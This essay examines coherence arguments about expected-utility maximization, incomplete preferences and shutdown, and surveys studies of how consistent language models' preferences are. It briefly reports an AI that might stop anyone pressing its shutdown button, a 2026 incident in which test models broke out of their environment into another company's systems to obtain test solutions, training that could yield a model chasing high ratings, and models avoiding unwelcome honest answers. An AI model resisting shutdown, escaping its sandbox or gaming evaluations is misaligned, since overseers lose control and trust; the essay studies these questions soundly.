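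Suppose two traders share a market with 100 apples and 100 oranges. One always spends 80% of her wealth on apples, and the other always spends 80% of his on oranges. If they are equally rich, an apple trades for one orange. If the apple lover has three-quarters of the wealth, 65% of all spending goes on apples, and an apple trades for about 1.9 oranges. The numbers of apples and oranges haven't changed, so a single agent with a fixed utility function over those totals would have the same exchange rate in both cases.

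*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses how much efficiency to expect. One speaker, J, argues that competition tends to eliminate systems that others can drain of resources, but sees no equally strong reason for a system to take every free gain. The other expects very capable AI systems not to pass up free gains.

Suppose, for example, that two directors on a hospital board must both approve any change of plan. One values saving a child as much as saving two old people, and the other as much as saving ten, so together they have the same preferential gaps as Robert. A coin toss will decide which offer they receive. On heads, they can save eight more old people by giving up one child. On tails, they can save one more child by giving up four old people.

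The second director vetoes the first offer, and the first director vetoes the second. Nobody has taken anything from the board, but if the directors had agreed to accept whichever offer came, they could have expected to save two more old people and the same number of children.

Wentworth and David Lorell use reasoning of this kind in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023) to argue that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Both directors would benefit from a deal, and once they make it, the board acts as though a child were worth somewhere between four and eight old people.

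In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, including those it could have followed earlier, and picks any available plan that no other plan beats. Petersen adapts the rule from one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen proves that an agent using the new rule can avoid dominated plans even when it is uncertain what will happen.

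The board has four plans. The table gives the expected gain from each by the two directors' own values, measured in old people saved.

| Plan | First director | Second director | Value of a child that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Accept only on heads | +3 | −1 | Less than 4 old people |
| Accept only on tails | −1 | +3 | More than 8 old people |
| Accept both offers | +2 | +2 | Between 4 and 8 old people |

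Petersen's rule excludes the first plan, because both directors prefer the last one. The board can pick any of the others, so it can avoid waste without first agreeing on what a child is worth. But each remaining plan is consistent with some fixed value for a child, so an outsider could describe the board as having held that value all along.

A commenter on Petersen's article makes this objection in general terms. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule merely completes them at the start. Petersen answers that being free to choose either option is different from preferring the one you end up with. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water will set off towards one of them. Once it has set off, you can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option before it started walking.

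The commenter's point matters more for Yudkowsky's essay, because the essay claims only that an observer could describe an agent's behaviour with consistent values. But the point has limits. When options are indivisible, an undominated plan, such as the package that saves four children and four old people, may fit no fixed weights. An agent may also meet options it didn't foresee, and Petersen proves that, under certain assumptions, these can never make its preferences fully complete. If Robert can compare any two groups of children and any two groups of old people, but never children with old people, he will always be free to save either as many children as he can or as many old people as he can.

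The distinction matters in practice for Thornley's later proposal to give AI systems preferential gaps so that they don't resist being shut down. The commenter worries that an AI might freely choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. This would be a problem for its operators even though the AI had originally been just as free to choose the other plan.

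## Does the argument tell us how capable AI systems will behave?

Suppose Thornley is wrong, and we can describe any agent that avoids waste as an expected-utility maximizer. It would take more than that to show how an advanced AI will behave. The argument from Robert to AI has three premises:

- Very capable agents don't waste things in ways that we can see. If we could see the waste, so could the agent, and it would stop.
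- An agent that avoids such waste looks like an expected-utility maximizer.
- Expected-utility maximizers are goal-directed, meaning that they act so as to bring about particular future outcomes across many circumstances. (The term has no agreed formal definition.)

People who worry about AI risk add that a capable goal-directed agent is dangerous if its goal is even slightly wrong, because it will tend to gather resources and protect its goal from changes. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) agrees that such an agent is dangerous but denies that maximizing expected utility makes an agent goal-directed.

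### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's objection concerns histories. A history is the full sequence of events and actions up to a moment, as opposed to the state of the world at that moment. Suppose we know which action an agent would take after every possible history. We can then define a utility function for a history *h* and an action *a*:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

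The agent scores 1 at every step. Any other behavior would score less, so the agent maximizes this function whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit them. Either could even be intelligent in principle, if it predicted the world accurately but never acted on its predictions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, which no theorem about utility implies.

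The pizza eater can use the same defence. Paying a penny to go from mushroom back to mushroom is a waste only if the final slice is all that matters, and this person may have enjoyed the swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started, but has wasted nothing if they wanted to visit Paris.

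Suppose an administrator has $1,000,000 left and can either buy Johnny's liver or train the nurses. He buys the liver because he believes that refusing an identified child is wrong in itself. We could give him a utility function that counts the lives he saves and subtracts 1,000 for every identified child he refuses. The liver scores 1, and the training scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. Yudkowsky can point out that training the nurses would have saved 99 more people, and the administrator may be very sorry about that, but no other choice would have been better by his own standards. Because he cares about what he does as well as how things turn out, he would have trained the nurses if Johnny had never applied for the transplant, even though Johnny would have died in that case too.

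The argument about waste still applies to the rest of Robert's spending. Once he has paid for Johnny, he wants to save as many other people as he can, and to do that he will need a consistent price per life. But the argument can't show that he should have refused to pay for Johnny, because it assumes that he cares only about the number of lives saved.

In a later comment, Shah gives another reason to doubt that the theorems could establish so much. If the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implied that AI is dangerous, the argument should also work in a universe without chance, where the AI can predict everything. Most of the axioms would be irrelevant there, and the theorem would establish little more than that the AI's preferences don't go in circles. It would be strange if that were enough to show that AI will kill us all.

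Shah leaves open the possibility that AI will be dangerous. He expects an AI that maximizes an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. He also thinks goal-directed AI is more likely than he did when he wrote the post, because deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by rewarding successful behavior) now seems to him a more plausible route to powerful systems.

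One reviewer of the post thinks Yudkowsky never made the claim Shah attacks. On this reading, Yudkowsky meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility. Shah replies that readers of the essay and the 2016 talk end up believing the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky intended it.

### Resources

Yudkowsky says that the pizza eater has no utility function, which seems to conflict with the claim that every agent maximizes one. John Wentworth addresses this in a review of the essay. In coherence arguments, some things, such as money, count as resources, and an agent's preferences are inferred from what it spends them on. An agent wastes money if, whatever happened, it could have reached the same state of the world for less. Many patterns of behaviour fail this test, so the argument has content. Wentworth adds that this works even for Robert, who values money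 only for what it can buy. The same reasoning should apply to a bacterium with a limited supply of energy.

Shah agrees, but points out that this assumes resources exist, the agent has no preferences about how it uses them, and it wants other things they can provide. These assumptions are easy to check for a bacterium but much harder to justify for a future AI when all we know about it is that it is intelligent. The administrator who won't refuse Johnny has strong preferences about how he uses money, so his spending doesn't show that he made a mistake.

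The two ended up close to agreement. Wentworth grants in the review that the theorems don't themselves establish that resources of the right kind exist. Wentworth relies instead on a separate argument, that agents with a large effect on the world will generally need resources whatever their goals are.

### Pressure to become consistent

Grace replies to Shah that we can learn what to expect from an argument even if it rules nothing out. A particular agent has particular preferences, and its behaviour may not serve them, although perhaps any behaviour could be coherent for some agent.

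Grace imagines an assistant bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7, which adds morning classes, and finally a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go in the morning. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

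The pressure could come from the agent itself, if it notices the problem and can fix it, from the developers who build or train the agent, or from competition with agents that waste less. Grace expects the agent to end up close to where it started. If Robert's price per life varies between $400,000 and $600,000, he is more likely to settle on about $500,000 than to start caring about one exact sequence of purchases. He will then save more lives with his money, making him more effective at pursuing a goal.

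This is a good answer to the claim that coherence arguments tell us nothing about what to expect. It applies less well to the administrator who refuses to turn Johnny away, because his preferences don't conflict. Any pressure on him to change would have to come from outside, for example from trustees who wanted the hospital to save more people.

Grace also notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. A system without anything like preferences might not face this pressure. Grace is unsure whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. AI Impacts, the research group that published the article, is similarly cautious in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). It expects some pressure towards coherence,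 and arguably towards goals, in systems that are already slightly goal-directed.

### What training rewards

In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he thinks the objection misses how the argument works. Developers train AI systems by grading the outcomes of their actions, and a strategy that goes in circles will get poor grades. Evolution does something similar to animals. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would "crush out" that preference. As evidence he cites a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems to get the solution to a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* describes the incident.

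Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise. The full argument must first show that the AI cares about outcomes, and then show what a capable agent that cares about outcomes will do. Yudkowsky's point about training addresses the first step, and coherence arguments address the second. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume the first step without saying so. The commenter does expect powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default, but no theorem guarantees this, so it may be possible to design systems that don't.

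The commenter describes a classroom stock market where the students don't care about making pretend money and just want the prices to show funny numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits, though they would be everywhere. Someone else objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade sensibly. That is true if anyone in the class wants the money, which is again an assumption about what the players care about.

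Yudkowsky seems right that training on outcomes makes Shah's stranger examples unlikely, since a twitching robot would be graded poorly. But the result depends on what the graders reward. If the participants who condemned Robert for choosing the hospital over Johnny graded an AI administrator, training might well produce one that never refuses an identified child. It might also produce one that aims for high ratings, a goal its developers didn't intend.

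### Are AI models' choices consistent?

Researchers can now test some of this on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that fit the answers.

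Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza eater's, compared with a quarter if answers were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The test is less informative about completeness, because the models had to choose. A model that splits its answers evenly could be exactly indifferent or have a preferential gap.

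Mazeika and colleagues also worked out exchange rates between lives, like those Yudkowsky wants Robert to have. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly. These rates come from curves of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. Each doubling adds the same utility, so going from one life to two counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An administrator who applied such a curve to gambles would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 100 or one, even though the coin toss saves 50.5 people on average. He would consistently maximize expected utility, but not the expected number of lives saved.

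Some later tests also find that models are fairly consistent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences, and found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and a perfect 1. The models it tested did worst on the requirement that adding a third option shouldn't change how they choose between the other two.

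Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) are less impressed. In *Incoherent Values?*, they point out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of answers. They took 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and produced three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying whatever made the outcome attractive or unattractive. They then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so a better version should never win less often than a worse one.

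On average, the models met this standard in 59.5% of cases, even though they ranked the seven versions almost perfectly when comparing them directly. Bigger models weren't reliably better. Letting a model reason before answering helped more, and raised the smallest version of GPT-5.4 from 25.3% to 58.2%. The models did best on statements about life and species, the category closest to Robert's problem, where those that reasoned first passed 89% of the time, compared with 39% on personal freedom.

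The test is strict, because a version that wins 10 times out of 20 counts as a failure if the next-worse version won 11 times. Win rates did mostly rise from worse versions to better ones. A model can also pass the test by always picking the same side, whichever version it sees. The results show that models' preferences are less orderly than the earlier work suggested, but not that models have no preferences.

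*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) comes closest to testing for a consistent price. Models are given a description of what somebody wants and estimate, among other things, what price change would make that person indifferent between two offers. If the answer is $30 between the first offer and the second, and $20 between the second and the third, it should be $50 between the first and the third. The models' judgments were not self-consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which people could extract money from language models with money pumps, which exploit inconsistent preferences. It also cites work in which models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but did so less when they reasoned for longer.

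*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. This need not contradict the last finding, because the paper defines incoherence differently. It splits a model's error into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. If Robert made the same choices every time, buying Johnny's liver and refusing to train the nurses, he would score zero, even though he is Yudkowsky's standard example of inconsistency.

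Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can also rise while a model improves. If error due to bias falls from 8 to 1 and error due to variance falls from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. In tests of models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and often higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train systems on the wrong objective.

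### Do models act on their preferences?

A model could answer questionnaires consistently without acting to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows only that a model's answers in one format often agree with its answers in another.

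Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affect the quality of models' work in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.

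AI judges that didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of doing better, since work written after a strong appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against work written without one. What the sponsor would fund could still affect their work, since they did worse when winning would pay for something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. So a model may rank outcomes consistently and still not work harder for the ones it ranks highest.

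The preferences that Wang and colleagues found affect what models choose to do, but many of these preferences concern the work itself. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, like putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A model could have preferences like these, and follow them with perfect consistency, without caring what happens after it finishes the task.
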